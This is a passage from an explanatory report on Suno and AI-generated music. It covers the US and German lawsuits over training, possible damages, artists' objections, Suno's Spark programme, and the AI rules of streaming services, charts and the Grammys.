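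These figures count uploads, though, and an AI song reduces other artists' royalties only if people play it. Believe's chief executive put AI-generated content at less than 0.5% of streams in April. If AI songs took 20% of a fixed royalty pot, a recording that would otherwise earn $400,000 a year would lose $80,000. The labels don't have to rely on today's share, because courts also consider what would happen if the practice became widespread. But the labels will need experts who can make a convincing forecast, and the writers who sued Meta had no such evidence.

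A second difficulty is that copyright has never protected musicians from competition. US law expressly allows anyone to record a soundalike of an existing recording if they don't copy the actual sounds, though they still need rights to the composition. A band that imitates a 1970s soul record may cost the record's owner money without infringing the recording. Suno can argue that its model does the same thing. The labels can reply that the band never had to copy tens of millions of files to learn the style, and that the fair use question is whether to excuse that copying.

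Suno says it trained its new v6 models without recordings from Universal or Sony. If v6 songs compete just as well as the older models' songs did, Suno could argue that those labels' recordings made little difference to the flood of AI songs. That argument would be much weaker if Suno used the older models, which were trained on the labels' recordings, to help produce v6.

Dilution also affects some recordings more than others. Chhabria doubted that AI books would take many sales from famous authors, whose readers seek them out by name, and thought that newcomers were at greater risk. The same is probably true of singers. Universal and Sony own recordings by both famous and new singers, but they may find it harder to show that generated songs replace the more famous recordings in the lawsuit.

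The labels may find better evidence in how producers use Suno than on streaming services. When producers generate samples instead of licensing old soul records, the owners of those records lose fees. That is a specific loss in an existing market, and a large one if Young Guru's guess is right. Suno would point out that producers could always avoid those fees by hiring musicians to imitate the records. Still, if Shulman is right that nearly every producer he meets uses Suno, he has made it easier for the labels to argue that Suno replaces their music.

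### The Thomson Reuters appeal

The RIAA and the publishers wrote their brief for a case about legal research. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, trained a search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw. The tool competed with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision in late September 2026. It was the first time a federal appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training.

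The appeals court filed its 32-page opinion under seal, so the public learned the result before the reasons. Bibas's ruling is the best guide to them. He found that Ross's copying threatened both Westlaw's business and its chance to sell training data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer’s Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Is*. Ross's users never saw the summaries, so the amount copied counted in its favour, but it still lost. This hurts Suno, whose argument also depends on outputs that contain none of the copied work. The labels also have an advantage because a song is far more creative than a summary of a legal point.

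But unlike Suno, Ross's tool was not generative. It found existing court decisions, as Westlaw does, so a lawyer who had Ross had little need for Westlaw. Someone who makes a song on Suno may still want to hear the singers they already like. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also noted that Ross competed more directly with the copied work than the companies in the larger AI cases do. Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross obtained the summaries through another company after being refused a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The labels may not be able to make a similar complaint.

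Saylor does not have to follow the Third Circuit, because Massachusetts is in the First Circuit. He can still adopt the Third Circuit's reasoning, but how much that helps the labels depends on whether the judges stressed direct competition or something broader, such as the lost market for training data.

### The Munich ruling

Only one court, the Munich Regional Court I in Germany, has ruled on whether Suno's training was lawful. On 31 July 2026 it largely upheld a claim by GEMA, the German collecting society for music. The next day, Green (2026), in *Humans 1, AI 0*, reported the ruling as Suno's first major court loss. The case concerned compositions, not recordings, and involved six songs, including Alphaville's "Forever Young", Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

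GEMA challenged both Suno's training and the songs it generated. It prompted versions 3.5 and 4 of the model with a song's title, its lyrics and a style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated each prompt between four and 176 times and submitted the outputs most like the originals. The court concluded that the model had memorised the original songs and that storing them in this form on German servers was itself copying. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Suno had argued that its model contained only learned patterns and that GEMA had steered it with narrow prompts.

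The need for repeated attempts doesn't refute the claim of memorisation. A tune of 12 notes drawn at random from a seven-note scale has about 13.8 billion possible forms, so 176 attempts would almost never produce a particular one. Real melodies are far more predictable, but the court also relied on the length and complexity of the matches. The number of attempts does matter for estimating how often an ordinary user would get a copy. Someone who doesn't type in the lyrics of "Daddy Cool" and try again dozens of times may never get one.

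German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that the exception covers converting songs into a form that a computer can analyse, but not keeping them in the finished model. The exception also requires lawful access, which Suno lacked because it had got around YouTube's cipher. In Massachusetts, Suno still disputes that the cipher controls access.

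More unusually, the court also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the court found all four fair use factors favoured the composers. The court distinguished the Anthropic and Meta cases because GEMA had shown that Suno could generate music substantially similar to the originals. The order, published by LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to use the six songs for training even in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Saylor is not bound by a German court's reading of US law, and the labels in his case have not alleged similar outputs, which that reading depended on.

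Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used the songs and pay damages, which the court has not yet calculated. The judgment is not final. Suno said that the ruling rested on "a fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and that it was considering an appeal. On 21 September, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) still described an appeal as an option. Suno has since retired the two models that GEMA tested and now screens lyrics for unauthorised use, so the same prompts might not work on v6.

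GEMA does not oppose AI training either. A week before the judgment, it launched PLAI, a service that licenses collections of music for it. GEMA's successful lawsuit is evidence that songwriters' representatives, like the labels, want payment.

### The second suits

In May 2026 Universal and Sony asked Saylor to add the 61,026 recordings they had identified to the original 560. Suno objected that the labels would have to prove they owned each one, often with decades-old contracts. Saylor refused the request on 18 August, the day he allowed the YouTube claim. He wrote that so many additions would cause "complexity and delay" and that Suno was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. He added that the labels could file a separate lawsuit.

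Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit on 18 September, nine days after Suno launched v6. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the suit covers 60,202 recordings. The labels make separate infringement claims for recordings from before and after 1972, when US federal copyright first covered sound recordings, and repeat the claim about YouTube.

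The labels also allege in the new suit, Campbell reported, that Suno trained v6 indirectly on unlicensed music. This will be harder to prove than the copying that Suno has admitted. If Suno trained v6 on users' choices between songs generated by its older models, it need not have copied the labels' recordings again. Even if it trained v6 on those songs directly, the right to make soundalikes would weaken the labels' case, because a generated song that only resembles a recording is not a copy of it. Their case would be stronger if they could show that Suno reused the old training files or that the generated songs contained pieces of the original recordings.

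Suno answered the new complaint on 20 October. It again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP and again denied that this was unlawful. Besides claiming fair use, it accused the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). On 30 October it asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. There was no public report of a decision by early December. He seems likely to agree, since he suggested in August that a parallel case could wait.

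Sony, the only major label still suing Udio, has done the same there. Hellerstein refused on 29 June to let it add more than 30,000 recordings to its original case. Sony filed a second suit over 30,117 recordings on 20 July, Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reported.

Some musicians, including Justice and Jason Isbell, are suing Suno without the labels. Isbell and several others have filed a proposed class action over Suno's use of musicians' identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

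### What the $9 billion figure means

US copyright law lets an owner who wins ask for statutory damages, which a court or jury sets for each infringed work without proof of the actual loss. The maximum is $150,000 per work, which comes to up to $84 million for the 560 works in the first case and $9.03 billion for the 60,202 in the second. The second sum is well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June.

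The $150,000 maximum applies only to wilful infringement. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000. In the Anthropic settlement, authors and publishers received roughly $3,000 a work, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026).

| Amount per recording | First case (560) | Second case (60,202) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $420,000 | $45 million |
| $3,000, as in the Anthropic settlement | $1.7 million | $181 million |
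| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

The possible awards in the second case therefore differ by a factor of 200, even if the labels win on every recording. Suno can challenge their ownership of each one, and some courts count a whole album as a single work, which would reduce the number of awards. Suno can also argue that it sincerely believed training was fair use, which would count against a finding of wilfulness. If Saylor accepts the fair use defence, Suno will owe nothing for the training copies, though it might still owe something for bypassing YouTube's copy protection.

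The maximum award matters most in negotiations. A company with $300 million in annual recurring revenue could probably survive a bill of $181 million but not one of $9 billion, so even a small chance of the larger bill gives Suno a reason to settle. This also explains why Suno wants a ruling on the 560 recordings first, which could show whether its defence works while only $84 million, plus any penalty for the YouTube downloads, is directly at stake.

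### No ruling soon

Some reports expected a decision in 2026, including Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026), which said in June that the cases against Suno and Udio were heading towards "a pivotal summer 2026 ruling". That was optimistic for Suno's case, because under the timetable in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025), the main motions were not due until 14 August. The judge would then have needed time to read the replies and decide.

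Saylor changed the schedule again on 30 October, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Both sides had until 20 November to gather evidence on the YouTube claim, and their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027. The main motions, including those on fair use, are due on 22 June 2027, ten months later than planned. A ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, and the losing side can appeal.

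A settlement could come sooner, as it did with Warner. Until one of these things happens, songwriters and producers who use Suno do not know whether US courts will find that the company trained its earlier models lawfully.

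## Which artists and organisations object, and on what grounds?

Most musicians who object to Suno do so through open letters, petitions and online complaints rather than lawsuits. About 1,000 put their names to a protest album with almost no music on it. These protests show that some musicians disapprove, but not how many. People sign letters they agree with, much as the songwriters Shulman meets tend to be those who use Suno. The musicians' reasons are more useful, because Suno has a good answer to some of them and hardly any to others.

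The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, from February 2026, is the letter aimed most directly at the company. Its seven signatories include the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, who is on the board of the Artist Rights Alliance, and the musicians David Lowery and Blake Morgan. Helienne Lindvall signed as president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, and Ron Gubitz as head of the Music Artist Coalition. The other two were Abby North of North Music Group and Chris Castle of the Artist Rights Institute.

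Their letter responded to Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, who had just argued against walled gardens. They wrote that gardens have walls to keep out "rabbits, deer, raccoons and wild pigs seeking a free lunch". They accused Suno of taking musicians' work, competing with it and supplying songs to people who collect royalties on fake streams. Complete Music Update pointed out that they ignored Warner's settlement with Suno and the millions of users who do not intend to defraud anyone.

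### Consent

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception that would let AI developers train on published works unless the owners had reserved their rights. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had worked for Stability AI, organised a protest album, *Is This What We Want?*, released on 25 February 2025. Its 12 tracks contain only the background noise of recording studios, and their titles together read "The British Government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". The 1,000 credited co-writers include Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Hans Zimmer. The album reached number 38 on the UK album downloads chart, and Paul McCartney added a track of tape hiss and clattering to the vinyl edition that November.

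The dispute was over whether AI companies should have to ask songwriters for permission to use their work, as an opt-in rule would require. Under the government's plan, a songwriter who did nothing would have given permission, even to a company they had never heard of.

Suno did not ask permission before it trained its early models. Shulman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WBUR, that technology "evolves very often faster than the law". That explains why Suno thought it could go ahead, but does not give musicians a reason to accept the training. Suno's better reply is that it now has licences. It trained v6 on music from Warner, and Shulman promised that Believe and TuneCore artists could choose whether to take part in new products. Complete Music Update argued that no later licence can morally justify the original copying. That is a fair point about the old models, but it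 does not settle whether a songwriter should refuse to use the new ones.

Musicians' organisations have since taken the same complaint to the labels. On 22 June 2026 a coalition wrote to record companies and publishers. *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (The Line of Best Fit, 2026) reported that the coalition wrote because artists and songwriters had received letters telling them that AI licences already covered their work. The European Music Managers Alliance coordinated the coalition's letter, and the signatories include Britain's Featured Artists Coalition and Ivors Academy. The Line of Best Fit counted 29 organisations and AI Musicpreneur counted 31. Suno may have the agreement of a recording's owner even if nobody asked the singer.

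### Payment

Merritt told the Associated Press that the AI music economy uses musicians' intellectual property "without transparency, consent, or payment". A Suno investor presentation that Billboard obtained in November 2025 supports her complaint about payment. According to Complete Music Update, Suno had spent $32 million on computing and $2,000 on training data. The training data spending works out to a hundredth of a cent per recording if Suno trained on 20 million recordings.

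Suno has signed its licences since then. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Axios that it was wrong to see the Warner partnership as "a deal about the data", because it was much broader. That may reassure a label with a share of future products, but it is less likely to reassure session musicians, whose union is suing Universal and Warner over AI licences, or independent artists, who Merritt fears will be left out of the label deals. Suno's agreement with Believe partly addresses her concern, since Believe's TuneCore distributes music by artists who have no label. Suno also hired Jeremy Sirota just after the letter appeared. As head of Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, he had argued to the British government that tech companies should not use independent music as "raw material" without permission.

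The letter is weak where it argues that, because AI output mostly can't be copyrighted, the economic value of a Suno song "lies solely with Suno". If nobody owns the copyright, Suno doesn't own it either. A user can still sell the song, though others may be free to copy it. A Nashville writer who uploads her own words and melody keeps the copyright in both, and they are what she is trying to sell.

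### Replacement of paid work

The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, has made a living for two decades by licensing atmospheric music to television programmes, games and advertisers. In May 2026 its company sued Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports the company's claim that its licensing revenue has fallen by nearly 80% since Suno's launch, with "a clear line of demarcation" at that date. It is harder for the two musicians to know why their income fell than by how much. Clients might have switched to a different generator or a cheaper human composer, or made fewer programmes. The musicians also have a financial interest in blaming Suno, because they are asking for damages. Comparing their income with that of similar acts whose songs have vocals would help to identify the cause, because a general slump in licensing should have hurt both.

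The larger figures are forecasts, and the organisations that commissioned them negotiate with AI companies. Goldmedia, in a study for the German and French collecting societies, predicted that AI would put 27% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, forecast a similar 24%, with a cumulative loss of €10 billion over five years. It expected AI-generated music to take about 20% of streaming revenue and 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background music for films and advertisements.

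The streaming part of that forecast looks high so far, because AI-generated content would have to grow more than fortyfold from Believe's April estimate to reach 20% of streams. The forecast for music libraries is more plausible, because a client who needs two minutes of calm background music may not care who made it. The American Dollar works in much the same market.

Evidence of actual losses is harder to find. The Moises and Teosto surveys differed widely on how AI has affected income, and both relied on musicians' opinions about what caused any change. A collecting society could measure the effect better by comparing payments to the same members before and after Suno's launch, separately for each kind of music.

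Even then, some musicians could lose most of their income without much change in the average. If 2% of musicians lost 80% of their income and everybody else lost nothing, average income would fall by only 1.6%. Something like this may be happening in Nashville. A producer who made two demos a week at $750 each would have earned $78,000 a year. Losing most of that to $96 subscriptions might have no visible effect on a national survey. Royalties may also fall unevenly. Complete Music Update notes that major labels can negotiate streaming contracts that protect their share from AI songs, which would leave independent artists with more of the loss.

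The best reply comes from musicians who use Suno to give other people work. Fortune (2026) interviewed Smith, a 49-year-old songwriter whose guitar playing had deteriorated because of Parkinson's disease. He hummed melodies into his phone, had Suno and Udio turn them into demos, and used the demos to show human players what he wanted. AI Musicpreneur (2026) quoted him as saying, "AI is not replacing anything for me." Without the demos, those players might have had nothing to record.

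Other users are less reassuring. Christopher "Topher" Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, writes lyrics with ChatGPT and has Suno perform them as a fictional gospel singer, Solomon Ray. "I can see why artists would be afraid," he told the Associated Press, since Ray never gets sick or injured and works faster than Townsend does. Smith and Townsend both use Suno, so the argument that it replaces artists is about particular uses rather than the program itself.

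### Names, voices and styles

The jazz pianist Jason Moran learned from a friend that Spotify had a new release under his name, though he hadn't made one. Developments Today's *Fake releases are showing up under real artists’ names* reports that his profile listed an EP called *For You* alongside his old albums for the Blue Note label. Moran said the music was indie pop and nothing like his own.

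Other victims include at least a dozen well-known jazz musicians, some of them dead. In The Honest Broker's *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?*, the critic Ted Gioia suggests that scammers chose jazz because its musicians have complicated discographies that few listeners know well enough to notice a fake.

Each fake earns little, but the same song can be used more than once. Time (2026) reported that an AI song on the singer-songwriter Ormella's page had a thousand plays on its first day, worth a few dollars. The same song also appeared on another musician's page under a different title. At $3 a page, someone who put it on 500 pages would make $1,500 in a day. In March 2026 Spotify introduced an optional feature that lets artists review releases before they appear on their profiles.

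Suno's safeguards would not have helped Moran much. Suno blocks prompts that ask directly for a known artist's likeness, but whoever made *For You* needed only his name, and only when uploading the finished music. Suno's watermarks could show that a track came from Suno, but not whether Moran had uploaded it. Distributors and streaming services are responsible for checking that. There is also no public evidence that *For You* came from Suno rather than another generator.

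Artists also object to imitation of their style, which Suno has more power to prevent. In September 2024 a member of The American Dollar asked Suno for a song like the duo's "Age of Wonder" and got one called "Echoes of Wonder". The lawsuit says the two songs have the same rhythmic structure and use of delay. Suno's current filter should reject a prompt that names the band, but a user can still describe its sound, and the law has always let human musicians imitate a style. The singer Doja Cat spoke out against AI music in June 2026, saying that fans had mistaken generated songs for hers.

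### Loss of craft

In the spring of 2026, students and graduates of Berklee College of Music in Boston protested against a course called "Bots and Beats: AI and the Future of Songwriting". Their petition had 418 signatures when Futurism's *Berklee College of Music Students Furious* appeared. Much of the petition concerned theft and the environment, and it named ChatGPT rather than Suno. But one graduate wrote that a paying student should be angry at having to use AI "in place of struggling through every assignment fully myself". On this view, students pay for the struggle, so a tool that removes it makes the degree worth less even if the songs improve.

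A second petition, *A Case for Boycotting the Berklee x Suno Partnership*, accused Berklee of "institutional betrayal" and said the college's core task was to cultivate mastery. According to a reposted news article, *Berklee College of Music Offers AI Course, Students Are Pissed*, the course's teacher, Ben Camp, lists a role as an adviser to Suno on LinkedIn. If that is correct, students had reason to want it disclosed on the college's website, whatever they thought of the course.

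Berklee replied that it had a responsibility to prepare students for technologies that affect their profession. The course is worth only two credits and covers how AI can hinder creativity as well as help it. Other schools have gone further. The University of Miami's *The Frost School partners with AI program to shape the future* (2025) quotes Shelton Berg, the dean of its music school, who saw "an internal mandate to jump into what’s new" and formed a partnership with Suno.

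Suno relies on established professionals in its reply. In BetaNews' *Suno Studio is an AI-powered audio workstation for artists and producers*, the producer Om'Mas Keith says that his work with Studio at a camp "ensured human touch and rigorous quality control". His statement doesn't address the students' worry, which is much the same as Autumn Rowe's. A college could test that worry by having two groups of beginners write songs for a year, one with a generator and one without, and then asking both groups to write a song unaided.

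### Synthesizers, drum machines and Auto-Tune

Brandon Carmody, a musician in Portland, Oregon, planned to launch his album *AI* at the record shop Music Millennium on 13 April 2026. He had written partial lyrics and melodies, which software expanded into full songs with AI-generated vocals, and he had been open about using AI. Willamette Week (2026) reported that the shop's owner, Terry Currier, cancelled the launch after an uproar on social media, complaints from employees and word of a planned protest. The cancellation came in the same month as Shulman's interview. Currier remembered a similar uproar when synthesizers and drum machines came out.

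Shulman's comparison holds in some ways. Drum machines also took work from session players, and many musicians thought using them was cheating. They later became ordinary studio tools, and producers built new styles around them. The producers of Cher's 1998 hit "Believe" at first hid their use of Auto-Tune, which corrects a singer's pitch, telling Sound On Sound that a different device had made the robotic vocals. If Suno is following the same path, hidden use could give way to open use, as Shulman says is happening.

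Unlike Suno, a synthesizer could be built without copying millions of songs. The older tools also leave more to the musician, who still has to program the drum machine's pattern or sing the line that Auto-Tune corrects. Suno can turn a short prompt, such as Carmody's "epic ’70s disco band heavy guitars", into a complete performance that competes with the recordings it learned from. Comparing Suno to the older tools therefore works well for a producer who generates a single drum part in Suno Studio, but badly for somebody who generates a whole song.

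*Say No to Suno* argues that AI differs from every earlier disruption because the phonograph, cassettes, CDs and streaming only reproduced and distributed music. That list leaves out instruments, including the sampler, which is the closest precedent. Hip-hop producers used it to copy other people's recordings, often without permission, until lawsuits made it normal to license the recordings and pay their owners. Sampling survived but became more expensive.

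### Spark

On 25 June 2026, Suno announced a programme of grants, mentoring and marketing support for unsigned adult singers, songwriters and producers who release music under their own names (Sinclair and Nguyen, 2026, *Introducing Spark*). Participants would keep the commercial rights to their work. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is paying grants to independent artists* put the grants at between thousands and tens of thousands of dollars per act. Participants also get free access to Suno's Premier plan, a manager at the company and places at its writing camps.

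In return, the terms required artists to promote each song on several social media platforms, "highlighting that it was made with Suno". A clause headed "Good Vibes Only" barred them from saying anything that showed the company, its staff or its products "in a negative light". Both this ban and Suno's right to use their names and likenesses in marketing continued after the programme ended. RouteNote's *Suno launches Spark to win over independent artists* (2026) adds that participants had to let other users remix their songs and might face temporary limits on working with rival AI companies.

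Suno appears to have softened the clause within days. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) criticised the ban on 29 June. The terms quoted in mxdwn's follow-up to that story only barred participants from disparaging "Spark or its participants", and said this "does not prevent you from speaking honestly about your experience". Neither outlet reported an explanation from Suno. By September, Suno had also relaxed the duty to promote. It now says videos should feel natural to the artist, but each post should still "clearly connect the song back to Suno". Every project must also include meaningful creative input from the artist, such as original lyrics or vocals.

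Saving Country Music's *AI Music Company Suno’s New “Incubator” Program is Especially Evil* predicted that artists desperate for support would take the money and then give testimonials. The grant may well be worth having for a musician without a label, but recipients' posts are weak evidence that the industry is growing comfortable with AI, even if the recipients mean what they say.

Suppose 60% of participants like Suno and 90% of those say so in public. If only 10% of the others would praise it without pressure, a listener can be 93% sure that praise is sincere. If the terms and the grant lead 80% of the others to praise it, the listener's confidence falls to 63%, barely above the 60% they could have assumed before hearing any praise. The softer clause should help, because unhappy participants can now say more. But Suno still chooses who takes part, and people who object to it are unlikely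 to apply.

Spark posts are therefore good evidence that musicians use Suno, but they don't reliably show that those musicians approve of it. They also show musicians being open about their use, though Suno pays for that openness. The programme began two months after Shulman's interview, so it can't have caused the change he described in April. It will make any later change harder to interpret, because some of the musicians who speak openly about Suno will be doing so under contract.

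### Have the objectors changed their minds?

Organised musicians were seeking terms for AI's use of their work well before Shulman saw a market shift. In April 2024 more than 200 artists, including Billie Eilish and Nicki Minaj, signed an Artist Rights Alliance letter that Fortune (2024) described as a plea to technology platforms over infringement. Fortune (2024) also reported that thousands of people, including Thom Yorke and Björn Ulvaeus, signed a statement against unlicensed training that October. That wording left room for licensing deals. In January 2026 Merritt helped organise a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation", with Cyndi Lauper and Bonnie Raitt, which urged AI companies to seek licences and partnerships.

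By June the managers' and songwriters' groups were taking AI licences as given and arguing about who had to agree to them and how to share the money. They had become more comfortable with licensing, though they were still wary. This shift came after the labels had started signing deals, and the groups may have judged that the deals would go ahead whether or not musicians agreed.

Opposition to Suno itself did not soften in the same way. On 3 June, the day the company announced its $5.4 billion valuation, the Human Artistry Campaign flew a "Say No to Suno" banner over an investors' conference in Santa Monica, according to The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message Directly*. Later that month the singer SZA condemned the use of her music to train AI models.

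Better contracts might eventually satisfy the organisations, but they would do little to satisfy the Berklee graduate who values the struggle of writing a song, or Music Millennium's customers, many of whom objected to AI-generated music itself. Carmody said he understood why the shop had to side with real-life bands.

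## What do streaming services, charts and awards accept?

Streaming services receive tens of thousands of AI-generated tracks a day, and most of the organisations that carry, rank or reward music introduced or tightened their rules on AI in 2026. These rules are evidence of how far institutions approve of AI music. Many also require musicians to disclose their use of AI, so they affect how open musicians are about it.

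The table gives the main rules as they stood in late 2026. "Admits" means an organisation accepts the music on the same terms as any other.

| Organisation | AI-assisted music | Fully AI-generated music | Date of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Admits | Labels it and leaves it out of recommendations | June 2025 |
| Spotify | Admits; artists may disclose AI in the credits | Admits, but by default does not recommend artists with AI-generated identities | April and September 2026 |
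| Apple Music | Admits; relies on labels and distributors to declare AI content | Labels it | March and August 2026 |
| YouTube | Admits | Admits, but uploaders must disclose realistic synthetic content | March 2024 |
| Bandcamp | Admits, unless AI made a "substantial part" | Bans | January 2026 |
| Billboard charts | Admits | Admits; has promised labels | August 2026 |
| UK Official Charts | Admits | No specific AI rule; suspends tracks that may infringe rights | Applied November 2025 |
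| ARIA Charts (Australia) | Admits, if "substantially human made" | Bans | August 2026 |
| Grammy Awards | Admits, but only the human contribution can win | Bans | 2023 |
| ASCAP and BMI, the largest US collecting societies | Register the song | Refuse to register it | October 2025 |

Some smaller streaming services are stricter than Spotify. TIDAL announced in June 2026 that fully AI-generated tracks would earn no royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. IMPALA (2026), which represents independent labels in Europe, wants every service to exclude "materially AI generated content" from recommendations and royalties.

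### Where the line falls

The recording industry announced two voluntary labels for AI music on 10 July 2026, with support from the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. According to ARIA (2026), the Australian record companies' trade body, "AI-Generated" applies if AI produced the whole recording or one of its main creative elements, such as the lead vocal. "AI-Assisted" applies if people performed the lead vocal and primary instruments and AI supplied some of the rest.

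The "AI-Generated" label therefore covers much more than fully AI-generated music. A song with a generated singer would get this label even if people played every instrument.

Neither label currently covers lyrics or composition. A chatbot could write an entire song, and the recording would need no label if people sang and played it. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) criticises this gap but also says a rule to close it would be unenforceable. Generated audio may contain traces of the software that made it, but generated lyrics leave no trace in the sound when a person sings them.

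This suits professionals who can afford musicians. Joe Nichols's "Say La V" began as a Suno demo, but he recorded it himself, so it would probably need no label. An amateur who wrote a better song but released Suno's version of it would have to label the recording "AI-Generated".

In mid-September 2026, Spotify began adding an "AI Persona" badge to profiles of artists who may not be real people. It said listeners disliked finding out that an artist who seemed human was AI-generated. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explained that the badge depends on the artist's name, pictures and public image, while separate credits cover the use of AI in the music. A person who releases fully AI-generated songs under their own name and photograph can therefore avoid the badge, while someone who writes and plays everything but invents a photorealistic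 singer to front the music may receive it.

### The charts

Josh Fawaz, a DJ and producer from Queensland, reached number two on ARIA's chart of Australian singles in May 2026 with a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer". He later updated the credits to disclose that the vocals and drums were AI-generated. On 25 August, when the song was in its sixteenth week on the chart, ARIA (2026) announced that wholly AI-generated tracks would no longer be eligible for its charts or awards. The rule covers only those, although the headline of McGuirk's (2026) report, *Australia bans AI-generated music*, sounds like a national ban.

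ARIA's guidance is the most detailed of any chart's. An AI-generated lead vocal or key instrumental part makes a track ineligible, but generated backing vocals under a human lead do not, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*. AI mastering, stem separation and AI drum machines are also acceptable. When asked whether AI was just another studio tool, like Auto-Tune, ARIA distinguished a person using tools from a performance with no person in it.

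ARIA can remove a track retrospectively and ask for a number-one award back. Artists can appeal to a committee and then to ARIA's board. But ARIA ruled that Fawaz's cover failed the new test "based on information provided by the artist", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. A producer in his position who hadn't disclosed using AI might still be eligible, so the rule gives musicians with a possible hit a reason to hide it.

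ARIA's chart rules adapt a stricter set of principles that IFPI (2026), the international body for record companies, published on 30 July. IFPI wrote them for the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and was working to extend them to more than 20 other charts, including those in France, Germany and South Korea. The principles require a chart to leave out a recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of six tests, one of which is that any AI service used must be "properly authorised and lawful". ARIA has left this test out of its chart rules for now because licensing is still changing quickly, but it applies the same test to its awards.

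The authorisation test could exclude a song made with only a little AI. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) pointed out that musicians would have to declare every AI tool they had used, and that only a small minority of tools are fully licensed. Another test excludes songs released against the AI service's own terms, which would keep songs taken from Udio's closed platform off the charts. It isn't clear whether Suno's v6 would pass the authorisation test, because Suno developed it with licences from Warner, BMG and Believe but has none from Universal or Sony, and IFPI's principles don't specify how many rights holders have to agree.

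IFPI lists neither the Billboard charts nor the UK chart among the charts adopting its principles. Billboard admits AI-generated songs, and one of them, Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz", reached the Hot 100, its main US singles chart, Stereogum reported. On the day ARIA announced its ban, Billboard promised only to identify such songs. Sweden had already excluded an AI-generated song from its chart in January 2026. MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* contrasted that exclusion with Billboard's policy and added that Britain's Official Charts Company had not yet had to take a definite position.

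However, in November 2025 the company had suspended the dance act HAVEN.'s song "I Run", citing possible infringement because streaming services had received takedown notices, according to the Australian site The Music. Billboard also withheld the song from its charts, citing "dozens" of such notices, Complex reported. The producer had sung it himself and used AI to make his voice sound feminine, and the singer Jorja Smith's label objected that the result resembled her voice. Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* reported that he then released a version sung by Kaitlin Aragon. The original would be a hard case for ARIA, because a person performed it but AI produced the voice that listeners heard.

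### The Grammys

The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, has allowed only human creators to be nominated since 2023. Its chief executive, the producer Harvey Mason Jr., said in The Verge's *AI is blowing up music. How should the Grammys handle it?* that using AI does not disqualify a song if the human contribution is "more than a de minimis amount" (more than trivial).

The Academy applies this category by category. If people wrote a song and AI sang it, the writers can compete for a songwriting award, but nobody can win for the performance. If AI wrote it and a person sang it, the singer can win for the performance. A songwriter can therefore compete for a Grammy with a song whose recording ARIA would exclude.

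Entrants must state whether they used AI. Screening committees can ask for evidence, but Mason admitted that the Academy is "a little bit at the mercy of people telling us". The Academy received about 24,000 entries last year, few enough for people to look at, while Deezer receives more than three times as many AI-generated tracks in a day.

### Disclosure

Artists tell their label or distributor how they used AI. The distributor adds this to the data that accompanies the recording, and the streaming service displays it. Spotify uses a shared disclosure format from DDEX, an organisation that sets data standards for the music business. Nobody in this chain has to check the recording itself for AI, so a false answer from the artist is passed on to every service.

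Asking musicians whether they used AI still helps. Many in the Sonarworks survey said they would acknowledge it if asked, and a question on the upload form reaches every uploader. But it would miss people who set out to deceive, and they have the most to gain from lying.

Spotify also reviews profiles itself for its persona badges. According to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*, it notifies artists, who can then accept the badge or appeal, and it plans to let listeners report profiles. This may work reasonably well for invented personas, but a producer's private use of Suno leaves nothing on a profile to report.

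### Watermarks and fingerprints

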